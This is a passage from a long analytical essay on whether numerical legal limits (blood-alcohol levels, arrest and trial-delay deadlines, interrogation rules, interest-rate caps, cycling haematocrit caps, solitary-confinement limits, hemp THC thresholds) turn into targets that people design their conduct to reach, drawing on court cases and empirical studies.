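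New York goes further and attaches different consequences to the same blood alcohol reading. It has a serious offence of driving while intoxicated and a lesser one of driving while impaired. A reading from 0.07% up to, but not including, 0.08% is initial evidence that the driver was impaired but not intoxicated, so a result under the 0.08% limit can still help convict him of the lesser offence.

Neither state expressly permits driving at 0.06%, or even at 0.04%. A California court applies the presumption below 0.05% only if it has no better evidence, and the prosecutor can supply some. The residual offence is harder to enforce because somebody has to observe the driving or examine the driver. Many drivers below the limit therefore have a fair chance of escaping a charge, but that does not make their driving lawful.

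### Forty-eight hours in jail

When American police arrest someone without a warrant, the Constitution requires a judge to decide promptly whether they had probable cause (adequate grounds) for the arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court left "promptly" undefined in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975). The vague word led to lawsuits that had federal judges overseeing local jails, and the Court then supplied a number in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991).

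Riverside County, California, combined the probable-cause decision with arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge. It allowed two days, not counting weekends or holidays, so someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. The Court ruled five to four that the county could combine the two proceedings but had to hold them as soon as reasonably feasible, and no later than 48 hours after arrest.

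A county that meets the 48-hour limit is immune from "systemic challenges", such as a class action against its whole routine. The limit is therefore close to a safe harbour for the county's procedures, but it gives less protection against individual claims. An arrested person can still win by proving that officials delayed his own hearing unreasonably, for example out of ill will, to gather evidence that would justify the arrest, or for no reason at all. After 48 hours, the government has to prove an emergency or some other extraordinary circumstance. Intervening weekends and the time it takes to combine hearings do not count.

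The right to complain about a shorter delay may be hard to use. The arrested person has to prove why officials kept him waiting, and the majority told judges to make generous allowance for transport, late-night bookings and busy officers. Riverside itself usually held arraignments on the last day possible for arrests early in the week. The majority left the lower courts to decide whether this practice had a legitimate reason or was "delay for delay's sake". But Riverside was open to that inquiry because it had already lost its immunity through its treatment of weekends. A county that held every hearing in the 47th hour, including at weekends, would have had a much stronger defence to a class action.

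Justice Scalia, dissenting, complained that the Court had turned *Gerstein* into "an authorization for 48-hour detention". He would have set the limit at 24 hours, also as a presumption, and would not have allowed any delay for the convenience of combining hearings. He argued that the common law had required an officer to take a prisoner to a magistrate as soon as he reasonably could. He cited an admission by Riverside's district attorney that police could complete nearly 90% of cases within 24 hours, which would mean they did not need the second day for most of the people they held.

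Scalia's description overstates the law, since the majority still allowed claims of unreasonable delay, but it is fairly accurate about what a county could rely on when it drew up its timetable.

### Canada's ceilings on trial delay

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees trial within a reasonable time. Under *Morin*, a 1992 decision, judges weighed the length of the delay, its causes and the harm to the accused, and lawyers argued over who was to blame for each day. For delay caused by a shortage of judges and courtrooms, the guideline was eight to ten months in a provincial court, plus six to eight more if the case went on to a superior court. Judges came to treat such delay as generally reasonable if it was within or near these figures.

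In *R. v. Jordan* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada replaced this system. Police had charged Barrett Jordan in December 2008 over a telephone drug-selling operation, and his trial ended 49.5 months later. He had waived or caused 5.5 months of the delay, which left 44 months. All nine judges agreed this was too long. The Court set aside his convictions and ordered a stay, which permanently ends a prosecution.

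A majority of five also set ceilings for future cases. They allowed 18 months from charge to the end of trial in a provincial court, and 30 months in a superior court or after a preliminary inquiry. Delay that the defence causes or waives does not count. Above the ceiling, a judge presumes the delay unreasonable and must order a stay unless the prosecution shows exceptional circumstances beyond its control. Neither the seriousness of the crime nor a chronic shortage of courtrooms qualifies as an exceptional circumstance. To get a stay below the ceiling, the defence must prove both that it made a sustained effort to speed the case up and that the case took markedly longer than it reasonably should have. The majority expected such stays to be rare.

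The majority foresaw that courts might treat the ceiling as the proper length of a trial. "It is not an aspirational target," they wrote, and they said the public should expect most cases to finish sooner. They gave this as a reason for letting an accused person succeed in a clear case before the ceiling had passed.

Justice Cromwell, writing for the other four, replied that the Charter guaranteed a trial within a reasonable time, and that the majority was now offering only one that finished "under the ceiling". He argued that a trial that takes markedly longer than it should is unreasonably late whether or not the accused tried to speed it up, so requiring proof of that effort took away part of the right. He cited the majority's own review of ten years of reported decisions, in which judges had found the delay unreasonable in about 20% of superior-court cases that finished within 30 months,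 and in a similar share of provincial-court cases that finished within 18. Under the new test, none of those defendants could obtain a stay without proving that they had pushed for an earlier trial.

The majority answered that reasonableness still governed both sides of the ceiling, and that the number only moved the burden of proof. That is correct but incomplete, because the burden below the ceiling also became heavier. An accused person who waited quietly lost a remedy that had been available under the old test. A presumption can therefore make conduct under a number safer for the state than it was before the number existed, even though the general standard still applies.

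Cromwell also predicted that such high ceilings would feed the culture of delay that the majority wanted to end. In British Columbia's provincial court, the median case in 2011–12 took 95 days and the average 259, against a ceiling of roughly 550 days. About 95% of those cases ended without a trial, so the figures make the ceiling look looser than it was for contested cases. The wait for a two-day trial was 12 to 16 months, depending on the courthouse, not counting the time before the court fixed a date. Cromwell also feared that the ceilings would lead to many stays in long cases. His two complaints are consistent, because an 18-month limit can be meaningless for a guilty plea and severe for a long trial. But the figures all come from before 2016, so they cannot show whether the quicker cases slowed down once the ceilings existed.

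Ten years later, the Court clarified how the test works but kept the ceilings of 18 and 30 months, according to *Jordan is here to stay* (2026), a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault on two rulings in drug and other criminal prosecutions.

 

Chief Justice Wagner thought the framework was already flexible enough for increasingly complicated trials, according to CKPG Today's *Supreme Court opts not to change existing rules on trial delays* (2026). One of the cases concerned Robert Vrbanic, one of 18 people accused in a drug-trafficking investigation. The lower courts had stayed his case because it ran four days over the ceiling, but the Supreme Court voted eight to one to send it back for trial, according to National Magazine's *Supreme Court clarifies the rules around Jordan exceptions*. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* explains that scheduling conflicts in a joint trial may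 justify exceeding the ceiling.

Parliament may further soften the consequences of exceeding the ceiling. The Globe and Mail reported that a spokesman for the federal justice minister had pointed to a bill under which exceeding it would not automatically have to lead to a stay.

### Complying with a regulation and still paying damages

Safety regulations often set a minimum, such as the force a seat belt must withstand, and a manufacturer complies by reaching it. Under American tort law, someone who is hurt anyway can usually sue. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, treats compliance as evidence that the manufacturer took reasonable care, but a jury may still find that a careful manufacturer would have done more. Regulators write minimum standards for typical cases, and a standard can be years out of date by the time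 of an accident.

Under the federal vehicle safety statute, complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. This is the opposite of a safe harbour, because manufacturers know in advance that meeting the numerical limit will not protect them.

Compliance becomes a full defence when federal law displaces the state claim, which lawyers call pre-emption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver was injured in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no airbag. The federal standard then in force required each manufacturer to fit airbags or other automatic restraints in at least 10% of its new cars, with the share to rise in later years. Honda had met the standard, but the driver argued that selling her a car without an airbag was negligent. The US Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four, even though the federal statute contained a clause preserving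 common-law liability. Because Honda had met the 10% requirement, it was not liable for leaving an airbag out of her car. The Court reasoned that regulators had deliberately chosen to phase in restraints gradually and allow a mix of devices, and that a state-law duty to install airbags would have obstructed that plan.

Eleven years later, the Court unanimously reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda*. A passenger had died wearing a lap belt in a rear inner seat, where the federal standard let manufacturers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt. The regulators had allowed the choice mainly because they doubted the better belt was worth its cost in those seats. They had no policy of keeping both belts in use, so the Court let the family sue.

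Von Wright's degrees of permission fit these cases well. In both, federal regulators had considered the manufacturer's option and declined to forbid it. They only tolerated Mazda's choice, and that did not bind a state jury. Honda had something closer to a right, because federal law also prevented the states from interfering. The text of a standard may not show which kind of permission a manufacturer has, and in these two cases the Court had to look at why the regulators had left the choice open.

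### The interrogation opinions of 2005

In the cases so far, lawmakers or judges added a number to a general ban, and the ban kept at least some force below that number. The US Justice Department's advice to the CIA on interrogation did much more to turn limits into permission.

A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to commit torture outside the United States. It defines torture by the intention to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering, and it sets no numerical limit. In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, who then led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed three opinions on the CIA's interrogation methods. The rest of the executive branch has long treated that office's opinions as binding. The CIA had described each method and the limits on its use. Interrogators could keep a detainee awake for up to 180 hours. They could waterboard him in no more than two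 sessions in 24 hours, and on no more than five days within a single 30-day period. Bradbury concluded that the methods would not violate the torture statute if interrogators followed these limits and the medical safeguards.

Within the CIA, the figures were restrictions. But Bradbury's conclusion covered everything up to them, so an interrogator could also use them to see how far he could go with written assurance from the department that would otherwise prosecute him. Someone keeping a prisoner awake for a fourth day could count the hours instead of asking whether the suffering had become severe, as he would have had to do under the statute alone. Kaplow argues that people follow a rule more closely when they can easily learn what it requires. That applies here too, but the certainty helped the people carrying out the conduct that the statute was meant to prevent.

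Congress added to the protection in December 2005 with the Detainee Treatment Act. The Act gave officials a defence if they did not know that an authorised interrogation practice was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on legal advice was an important factor in assessing what such a person would have known.

On 24 August 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder opened a preliminary review of certain interrogations and announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the Office of Legal Counsel's guidance. The CIA had last used waterboarding in March 2003, so for that method the promise protected people who had relied on opinions that predated the 2005 limits. The inquiry ended in 2012 without charges, even against interrogators suspected of exceeding the guidance.

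Holder's announcement did not change the torture statute. Von Wright asks whether an authority that tolerates an act is only stating its intentions or promising not to interfere, since only a promise binds it. An interrogator could reasonably have taken Holder's words as a promise, and the Justice Department kept to them.

By then President Obama had told officials, in January 2009, not to rely on the advice, and the Office of Legal Counsel had withdrawn the 2005 opinions that April. The Justice Department's ethics office, in a report released in February 2010, expressed serious concerns about parts of Bradbury's analysis, including his readiness to accept the CIA's account of its own programme, but did not find that he had committed misconduct. It did find misconduct by two lawyers responsible for the 2002 opinions, but David Margolis, a senior department official, overruled that finding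 and concluded that they had shown poor judgement.

James Comey, the deputy attorney general in 2005, had objected to the opinion on using several methods together before Bradbury signed it. Separate limits leave a gap, because interrogators can respect each one while the prisoner suffers the effects of all the methods at once. The torture statute does not have that gap, because it applies to the suffering as a whole.

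Withdrawing the opinions stopped later interrogators from relying on them. The government still could not easily prosecute interrogators who had already relied on them, because those interrogators had followed its own written advice.

In the table, the third column describes conduct that complies with the number, which for a safety minimum means meeting it.

| Rule | The number's legal job | What the law does with conduct that complies | Who bears the burden of proof |
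|---|---|---|---|
| California's 0.08% blood-alcohol limit | Defines an offence and raises a presumption of impairment | A separate impairment offence still applies | The prosecution, which must also overcome a presumption of sobriety below 0.05% |
| 48-hour limit in *McLaughlin* | Near safe harbour for a county's routine; presumption in individual cases | Unreasonable delay is still unlawful | The arrested person up to 48 hours; the government afterwards |
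| 18- and 30-month ceilings in *Jordan* | Presumption | Unreasonable delay can still end a case, but rarely | The defence below the ceiling; the prosecution above it |
| Safety standard in an ordinary tort claim | Minimum duty, and evidence of reasonable care | The manufacturer may still be liable | The injured person |
| Safety standard that pre-empts state claims, as in *Geier* | Safe harbour in effect | The state-law claim fails | The manufacturer, on pre-emption |
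| Interrogation limits of 2005 | Written assurance that conduct within them was lawful | The torture statute stayed in force, but the department promised not to prosecute | Never tested, because prosecutors brought no charges |

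## Do people move up to the limit?

Justice Cromwell warned that ceilings of 18 and 30 months would feed a culture of delay in Canadian courts. To test that prediction, a researcher has to estimate how long cases would have taken without the ceilings. Economists who study taxes face the same problem and have a standard way of dealing with it.

### Measuring a pile-up

If people gain by staying on one side of a threshold, more of them than usual should turn up just inside it, which economists call bunching. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) looked for it in American tax returns. A kink point is an income above which the government takes a different share of each extra dollar. Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the wages of low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where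 people begin to owe income tax, but none at any other kink.

To measure bunching, a researcher sorts the cases into narrow bins, sets aside the bins around the threshold and fits a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the gap gives an estimate of how many cases each bin would have held without the threshold. The excess mass, B, is the difference between the actual and estimated numbers, added up over the bins just inside the threshold:

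B = Σ (observed cases − expected cases).

In an invented example, police count cars on a road with a 55 mph limit. The curve predicts 100 cars at each speed from 50 to 54 mph, or 500 in all, but the police count 620, so the excess mass is 120 cars. Dividing by the 100 cars expected at each speed gives 1.2. The pile-up is therefore as large as if every driver who would have exceeded the limit by up to 1.2 mph had slowed to stay within it.

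That interpretation assumes the extra drivers slowed down from above the limit, but the count would be the same if they had sped up from 45. To tell which happened, a researcher can look for speeds with fewer cars than expected. A dip just above 55 suggests that the limit slowed drivers down, while a dip at lower speeds suggests that it led them to speed up. If the extra drivers came from a wide range of speeds, the dip may be too shallow to see, and the researcher would still need to compare speeds over time or with another road.

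Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008 to see which incomes people had moved from. A Pakistani taxpayer who crossed into a higher bracket paid the higher rate on her whole income, which created a jump in tax that economists call a notch. Suppose the rate is 5% up to 400,000 rupees and 7.5% above that (again, invented figures). Someone who earns exactly 400,000 keeps 380,000, while someone who earns 405,000 keeps only 374,625. She would have to earn about 410,800 to be as well off as at 400,000.

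Nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust her income would choose to earn 405,000. Kleven and Waseem found a pile-up of taxpayers below the notches and a shortage above them, so people had moved down. But about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in the ranges where earning less would leave them with more after tax had not responded. Dividing the observed bunching by the share who did respond gives an estimate of how large it would be if nothing held people back, which is ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, uses the same comparison between the pile-up and the shortage.

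Taxpayers with filing experience were less likely to end up in the self-defeating ranges, which suggests that bunching can grow as people learn where a threshold is. When the government gave wage earners an alternative schedule without notches in 2008, the bunching at the old notches disappeared. This is better evidence that the notches caused the bunching than any curve fitted to a single year's data.

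Excess mass does not show people's motives, or even whether they changed their behaviour. Saez notes that a simple model of tax evasion can account for his results, in which case self-employed people may have worked as much as before and changed only the income they declared. Kleven and Waseem compared wage earners' declared income with the wages third parties reported for them, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf studied elderly Americans whose annual drug spending bunched around a gap in their insurance cover. Several economic models reproduced the basic pattern but predicted very different spending by the same patients under other insurance contracts.

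The expected number of cases is also an estimate, and results can depend heavily on how it is made. Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, reanalysed Saez's data on married taxpayers. The usual method of drawing the curve gave an elasticity of 0.30, meaning that reported income rises by 0.30% when the share a taxpayer keeps of each extra dollar rises by 1%. Song's method gave 0.41. The usual estimate also fell from 0.44 to 0.30 as the curve became more flexible. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods overestimated bunching in an application to charities, and proposed following the same organisations or people over time. These problems make the exact size of a pile-up less certain, though a large, sharp one is still hard to explain away.

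### Lenders at the ceiling

Many American states limit what lenders may charge. A lender that charges exactly the legal maximum might have charged more without the law, in which case the limit lowered its price, or less, in which case the limit raised it.

Lenders could all move up to a legal maximum by treating it as what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a figure that each expects the others to choose. Competitors need such a figure when they would all like higher prices but cannot legally agree on one. A maximum set by statute is an obvious candidate because every lender knows it and knows that the others do. If they all charge it without discussing it, economists call the result tacit collusion.

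The table shows how this could affect four borrowers under a new law that caps interest rates at 18%. The borrowers and their rates are invented, and their loans are all the same size.

| Borrower | Rate before the cap | Rate if the cap only lowers higher rates | Rate if every lender settles at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| D | 24% | 18% | 18% |
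| **Average** | **17.75%** | **15.75%** | **18%** |

If every lender charges the 18% cap, C and D pay less than before, but A and B pay so much more that the average rises. No lender has broken the law, so an official who checked only for rates above 18% would report that the cap had worked. D might also lose her loan if her lender can't cover the risk at 18%.

Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, tested this on American credit cards in the 1980s, when most issuers faced a ceiling set by a state. Their 2001 working paper of the same title reported that well over half of issuers charged exactly their ceiling. The ceilings may have been holding some of those rates down, so that figure alone is weak evidence that banks moved up to the limit. They therefore used a statistical model that allowed for banks that would have charged more, and still found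 that a statistically significant share matched a ceiling that did not bind them. Tacit collusion at these ceilings was common in the early 1980s but had become harder to sustain by the end of the decade, when banks were competing in a national market.

The working paper also reports that collusion was more common where a few issuers dominated the market or where costs were high, and less common where the ceiling was higher. Issuers had more to gain by undercutting a high ceiling, which probably made it harder to keep them all charging it. New issuers entered more often where the model indicated collusion and less often where it indicated a binding ceiling. This supports Knittel and Stango's interpretation, since collusion should raise profits and attract competitors, while a binding ceiling should reduce profits and deter them.

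Payday loan records from Colorado show in more detail how prices changed over time. Payday lenders make small loans that borrowers are meant to repay from their next pay cheque. In 2000 the state had just limited the charge on such a loan to 20% of the first $300 and 7.5% of the next $200, so the maximum was $60 on a $300 loan and $75 on a $500 one. State examiners visited most stores every year or two and recorded the 30 most recent loans at each. In *Payday Loan Pricing*, DeYoung and Phillips (2009) used 35,098 of these loans, which 186 companies made at 610 stores between July 2000 and December 2006.

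The share of loans carrying the maximum charge rose from 69% in 2000 to 97% in 2006. The average discount below the maximum, counting loans with no discount as zero, fell from $2.58 to $0.36. Dividing these averages by the share of loans below the maximum gives a discount of roughly $8 per discounted loan in 2000 and $12 in 2006. The overall average therefore fell because far fewer loans were discounted, not because the discounts got smaller.

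DeYoung and Phillips also found that loans initially cost less in areas with many payday companies, but that this difference later disappeared. Lenders instead began to charge new customers less than repeat customers, with the largest discounts where they had the fewest rivals. The journal version, *Interest rate caps and implicit collusion* (DeYoung and Phillips, 2013), again describes the drift towards the ceiling as consistent with implicit collusion, alongside weaker rivalry.

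Other factors could also explain the rise. Chains charged more on average than independent stores, and by 2006 they had bought or displaced many independents and owned 87% of the stores. U.S. consumer prices also rose by about 17% over those years while the maximum charge on a $300 loan stayed at $60, so a ceiling that didn't constrain some lenders in 2000 may have constrained them later. The records begin just after the ceiling took effect, so they can't show what the same lenders charged without one. DeYoung and Phillips included variables for owner type and year, which helps account for the change in ownership. The rise to 97% is strong evidence that prices moved up to the limit, but weaker evidence that the limit caused all of the movement.

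The drift in charges was visible only in dollars, the unit in which the law set its limit. The annual percentage rate, the usual measure of loan prices, showed no steady trend between 2000 and 2006 because it depends heavily on the length of the loan. A $60 charge on $300 is about 521% a year for a 14-day loan and about 261% for a 28-day one.

Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* reproduces the abstract of a study of petrol prices in eight eastern Canadian cities between 1999 and 2007. The study compared cities in the Atlantic provinces with cities in Ontario and Quebec, which had no ceiling, and found that price-ceiling laws were associated with higher prices. The researchers suggested that the ceilings had acted as focal points, but said that they could not confirm collusion without data from individual firms.

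### When prices did not rise to the cap

Laboratory experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the effect. *Collusion through price ceilings?* describes a market designed to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible, because the researchers thought earlier experiments had used conditions unfavourable to collusion. They still found collusion no more likely with a ceiling than without one. This is weak evidence about Colorado, because volunteers have much less time to learn each other's habits than lenders who compete for years. But it does count against the idea that a published maximum alone is enough to raise prices.

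The threat of a stricter cap has brought prices down. In November 1991 members of Congress threatened to impose a binding federal limit on credit-card rates. Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, found that rates fell afterwards, and fell further at large and politically visible issuers. When a bank announced a cut in this period, its share price and those of its rivals rose by more than expected from market movements, which did not happen with cuts at other times. Investors may have thought that each cut made a federal cap less likely. A lender facing such a threat has a reason to stay well below the existing ceiling, since charging the maximum could provoke a lower one.

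A binding cap can also lower prices for some borrowers and leave others without a loan. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, sorted borrowers into ten groups by credit score and looked at what happened after states capped interest rates. Loan balances fell by about 8% in the riskiest group, whose delinquency rate was more than six times the average of the others. The drop doesn't show whether those borrowers were spared expensive debt or lost access to credit they needed.

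### The 50% haematocrit limit

Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Endurance athletes were injecting a manufactured version by the early 1990s. Sports authorities had banned it, but laboratories had no test for it. They could easily measure haematocrit instead, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, which rises when an athlete takes EPO.

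In 1997 the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), which governs professional cycling, barred men from racing if their haematocrit was above 50%. A rider over the limit had to rest for about two weeks. The UCI presented the rule as a health check, because thick blood makes clots more likely, and did not treat a high reading as a doping offence. EPO remained banned whatever a rider's haematocrit. But a reliable urine test reached cycling only in 2001, so for four years the UCI could do little to enforce that ban against a rider at 49%.

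The slack depended on the rider's own blood, as it had depended on a shark's own fins. If a rider's natural haematocrit is h, the cap lets him raise it by a proportion of

50/h − 1.

A rider who starts at 40% can raise that reading by a quarter before reaching the limit, while one who starts at 48% can raise it by only about 4%. In a 1998 letter in *The Lancet*, Saris and colleagues reported that professional cyclists they had tested in the early 1980s, before EPO was available, averaged about 43%. So the limit left a typical rider considerable room to dope, and riders with naturally low readings had the most.

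The American cyclist Tyler Hamilton wrote in his memoir *The Secret Race* (2012) that team doctors tracked riders' haematocrit with portable centrifuges and planned their doping around the 50% limit. In a sworn statement published by the US Anti-Doping Agency in 2012, Lance Armstrong's former teammate Jonathan Vaughters said that a team doctor at the 1998 world championships had smuggled a bag of saline past an inspector so that Armstrong could dilute his blood before a test. A rider could therefore exceed the limit in training and fall below it in time for a test.

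Some riders were above the limit before it existed. In 1999 the French newspaper *L'Équipe* published haematocrit values for nine riders in the Gewiss team. In January 1995 they ranged from about 33% to 43%, and later that season from 51% to 60%. All nine would have failed the 1997 check. If a rider like these raced at 49% after 1997, he was still raising his haematocrit with EPO, but probably by less than he would have without the limit.

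The limit may also have encouraged hesitant riders to start doping, by setting a level at which it seemed medically safe and unlikely to end their season. Hamilton says he began taking EPO in 1997. A few memoirs cannot show how many riders started because of the limit and how many would have started anyway.

Cross-country skiing had a similar cap on haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. Stray-Gundersen and colleagues (2003) examined blood samples from the 2001 world championships and judged the profiles of half the medal winners highly abnormal, compared with 3% of skiers who finished between 41st and 50th. They combined several blood measurements, which revealed signs of doping in athletes whom the cap allowed to race.

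### From a common cap to a personal baseline

In 2008 the UCI introduced the athlete biological passport, which compares a rider's blood with his own earlier samples. Testers take blood several times a year, often without warning. The laboratory measures haemoglobin and the percentage of reticulocytes, which are newly formed red cells. EPO raises the number of new cells. When a rider stops taking it, or puts stored blood back into his body, his haemoglobin stays high while he produces fewer new cells.

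The laboratory combines the two measurements in a figure called the OFF-score:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage).

A rider with 150 grams of haemoglobin and 1% reticulocytes scores 150 − 60 = 90. If he takes EPO and then stops before a race, he might have 165 grams and 0.25%. His score would then be 165 − 30 = 135, which is 50% higher, although his haemoglobin is only 10% higher.

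A computer model then calculates the expected range for this rider. At first it uses the range found in similar athletes, which is wide. Each new sample narrows the range towards his own normal values. Suppose that after several samples his expected haematocrit range is 38% to 44% (invented figures). A reading of 48% would now stand out, although the old rule would have let him race.

A value outside the range leads to an expert review, not an automatic ban. The experts don't know whose profile they are reviewing, and they consider other causes, such as illness, altitude or a badly stored sample. If they agree that doping is the likely explanation, the rider can respond before the authorities bring a case. In 2011 the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld a ban on the Italian rider Pietro Caucchioli and banned another Italian, Franco Pellizotti, whom an Italian tribunal had cleared. In both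 cases the court relied on passport evidence, without a positive test for any drug.

Zorzoli and Rossi, who worked on the UCI's programme, reported in 2010 that very high and very low reticulocyte readings in blood tests had become much rarer since the passport began. This fits either a decline in heavy doping or a switch to smaller, more careful doses.

Ashenden and colleagues (2011) showed that athletes could dope while staying within the passport's limits. They gave ten volunteers small injections of EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The volunteers' total haemoglobin rose by about 10%, roughly as much as from reinfusing two bags of blood, and the passport software flagged none of them while they were taking the drug. An athlete with a good doctor can therefore still aim for the upper limit of a personal baseline. But the passport removed the extra room that the 50% limit had given riders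 with low natural readings, and it let officials enforce the general ban on doping below that limit.

### Fifteen days in solitary confinement

The United Nations adopted the Nelson Mandela Rules, its minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, in 2015. The rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and they prohibit prolonged solitary confinement, defined as more than 15 consecutive days. They allow shorter periods only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and for as short a time as possible. A prison that routinely kept people in solitary confinement for 14 days would therefore violate the rules even though it stayed within the 15-day limit.

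The definition sets thresholds for hours and days, and prison staff control both. They can let a prisoner out for slightly more than two hours, or interrupt the stay. If the only limit is on consecutive days, a prison could hold someone for 15 days, move him elsewhere for one, and begin again, keeping him in isolation for 57 days out of 60.

Canada replaced its segregation cells with Structured Intervention Units in November 2019. The law requires staff to offer prisoners at least four hours a day outside their cells, including two hours of meaningful human contact, but sets no maximum number of days. The criminologists Jane Sprott and Anthony Doob analysed prison service records of 1,960 stays from roughly the first ten months. In a 2021 report, they classified 28.4% of the stays as solitary confinement under the Mandela Rules. A further 9.9%, or 195 stays, lasted more than 15 days under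 such conditions, and they described these as torture or other cruel treatment.

These figures show that isolation continued under a new name, often past the UN limit, but not that the 15-day limit led anyone to lengthen a stay. To show that, Sprott and Doob would have needed to find an excess of stays ending on day 14 or 15, and evidence that those stays would otherwise have been shorter. The pandemic disrupted prisons during most of the period, but Sprott and Doob examined that explanation in an earlier report and did not think it accounted for the failures.

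New York's HALT Act, in force since March 2022, addresses interruptions by limiting segregated confinement to 20 days in any 60-day period, as well as to 15 consecutive days. The prisoner who could have spent 57 days in isolation may now spend no more than 20. The act defines segregation as more than 17 hours a day in a cell, so a prison cannot avoid the rule by adding an hour or two outside. Prisoners whom staff still want to keep apart must go to residential rehabilitation units, where they get seven hours a day out of their cells.

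Relabelling was still possible, because the benefit of a rehabilitation unit depends on prisoners getting their seven hours out of their cells. Many prisoners told the Correctional Association of New York, an independent body with legal authority to inspect the state's prisons, that they did not. A prisoner moved on day 15 to a unit that kept him in his cell for most of the day would appear in the records as a success for the Act.

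In one respect, New York officials do appear to have moved up to a limit. For most disciplinary offences, the Act allows only three consecutive days of segregation. Longer stays, up to 15 days, require a listed serious act and a finding that it was especially dangerous. In June 2024 a state judge ruled that the corrections department had been using the 15-day maximum to confine people for more than three days without making the required findings.

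Enforcement weakened further after prison officers began an unauthorised strike in February 2025, with HALT among their main complaints. The department suspended parts of the Act during the staffing crisis. Prisoners went to court, and later that year a judge ordered the department to resume compliance. Records of stays from 2025 would therefore reflect both the 15-day limit and the state's failure to apply it fully for part of that year.

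### What separates the two results

People move up to a limit only if they want more of what it caps. A lender earns more by charging more, and a cyclist rides faster with more red blood cells, so each has a reason to go up to the limit. Prison staff have less to gain from extending a two-day stay in isolation to 15 days. They have reason to resist a cap mainly when they want to isolate a prisoner for months, which may be why the evidence from Canada and New York includes more days beyond the cap and relabelled units than short stays stretched to the limit.

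People also need to be able to control the number if they are to move up to the limit. Lenders could set their charges to the dollar, cyclists had centrifuges to test their blood, and chip makers can design a product to a published specification. A driver in a bar cannot easily tell a blood-alcohol level of 0.07% from one of 0.09%, so a driver who wants to be sure of passing the test has to stop some way short of the limit. Few people drink to reach a particular reading anyway. When American states lowered their limit from 0.10% to 0.08%, alcohol-related traffic deaths typically fell by about 7%, according to a 2001 review for the US Task Force on Community Preventive Services.

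Whether people move up to a cap also depends on how others respond. Competition keeps people away from a cap only when they can win by doing less of what it limits. Credit-card issuers found it harder to keep their rates at the ceiling once banks from other states could compete for their customers, and in 1991 the threat of a lower ceiling also made high rates risky. In cycling, competition pushed riders toward the cap, because those who stayed at their natural haematocrit lost races to those who raised theirs.

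Movement up to a limit can take years to appear. In Colorado, almost a third of payday loans were still below the maximum in the year the cap began, and a reviewer then could reasonably have concluded that lenders were not treating the cap as a target.

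## How are products designed to fit just under a limit?

Colorado's payday lenders took about six years to settle at their cap. A manufacturer can reach a cap sooner because it can design a product to the published limit. American makers of hemp sweets did this with a limit on THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, and the chip company Nvidia did it with limits on exports to China. They then competed on qualities the limits did not measure.

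### A limit for plants, applied to sweets

Hemp and marijuana are the same species. Farmers grow hemp for fibre, seed and cannabidiol (CBD), a compound that doesn't intoxicate. They grow marijuana for delta-9 THC, the compound mainly responsible for the high. In the 2018 farm act, Congress removed hemp from the federal drug ban and defined it as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight.

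The 0.3% limit comes from a 1976 botanical classification by Ernest Small and Arthur Cronquist, who divided cannabis plants into two classes by the delta-9 THC in their dried leaves and called the cutoff arbitrary. It works reasonably well for plants, since a gram of dried hemp at the limit contains 3 mg of delta-9 THC, while a gram of marijuana at 20% contains 200 mg.

But the 2018 definition also covered extracts and other derivatives, so manufacturers could apply the same percentage to food. If a product weighs m milligrams, the THC it may contain is

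T = 0.003 × m.

A 4 g sweet may contain 12 mg and a 50 g chocolate bar 150 mg. Perez Uribe Guinassi reports in *Part of a federal ban on hemp products has now begun* that a typical hemp gummy contains 2.5 to 10 mg, so an ordinary sweet may contain more than a usual dose. In California, a package of edibles sold by a licensed cannabis shop may contain at most 100 mg. A hemp bar could therefore be stronger than any edible sold in those shops and still fall outside the federal drug ban.

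A confectioner can also use the formula in reverse to work out how heavy a sweet must be. A sweet with 10 mg of THC has to weigh at least 10/0.003 milligrams, or about 3.3 g. If it is too light, the maker can add sugar without removing any THC. The percentage is therefore much less informative about a food, whose other ingredients the maker can choose, than about a plant, which people smoke by the gram.

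### The compounds the number left out

The 2018 limit named only delta-9 THC. Delta-8 THC, which differs only in the position of one double bond, is also intoxicating, though usually less so. Cannabis plants make only traces of it, but manufacturers can produce large amounts by chemically converting CBD from legal hemp. Our 4 g sweet could contain 12 mg of delta-9 and any amount of delta-8 without exceeding the limit.

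Raw cannabis also contains THCA, an acid that turns into delta-9 THC when someone heats or smokes it. Chemists work out the total as

total THC = delta-9 THC + 0.877 × THCA,

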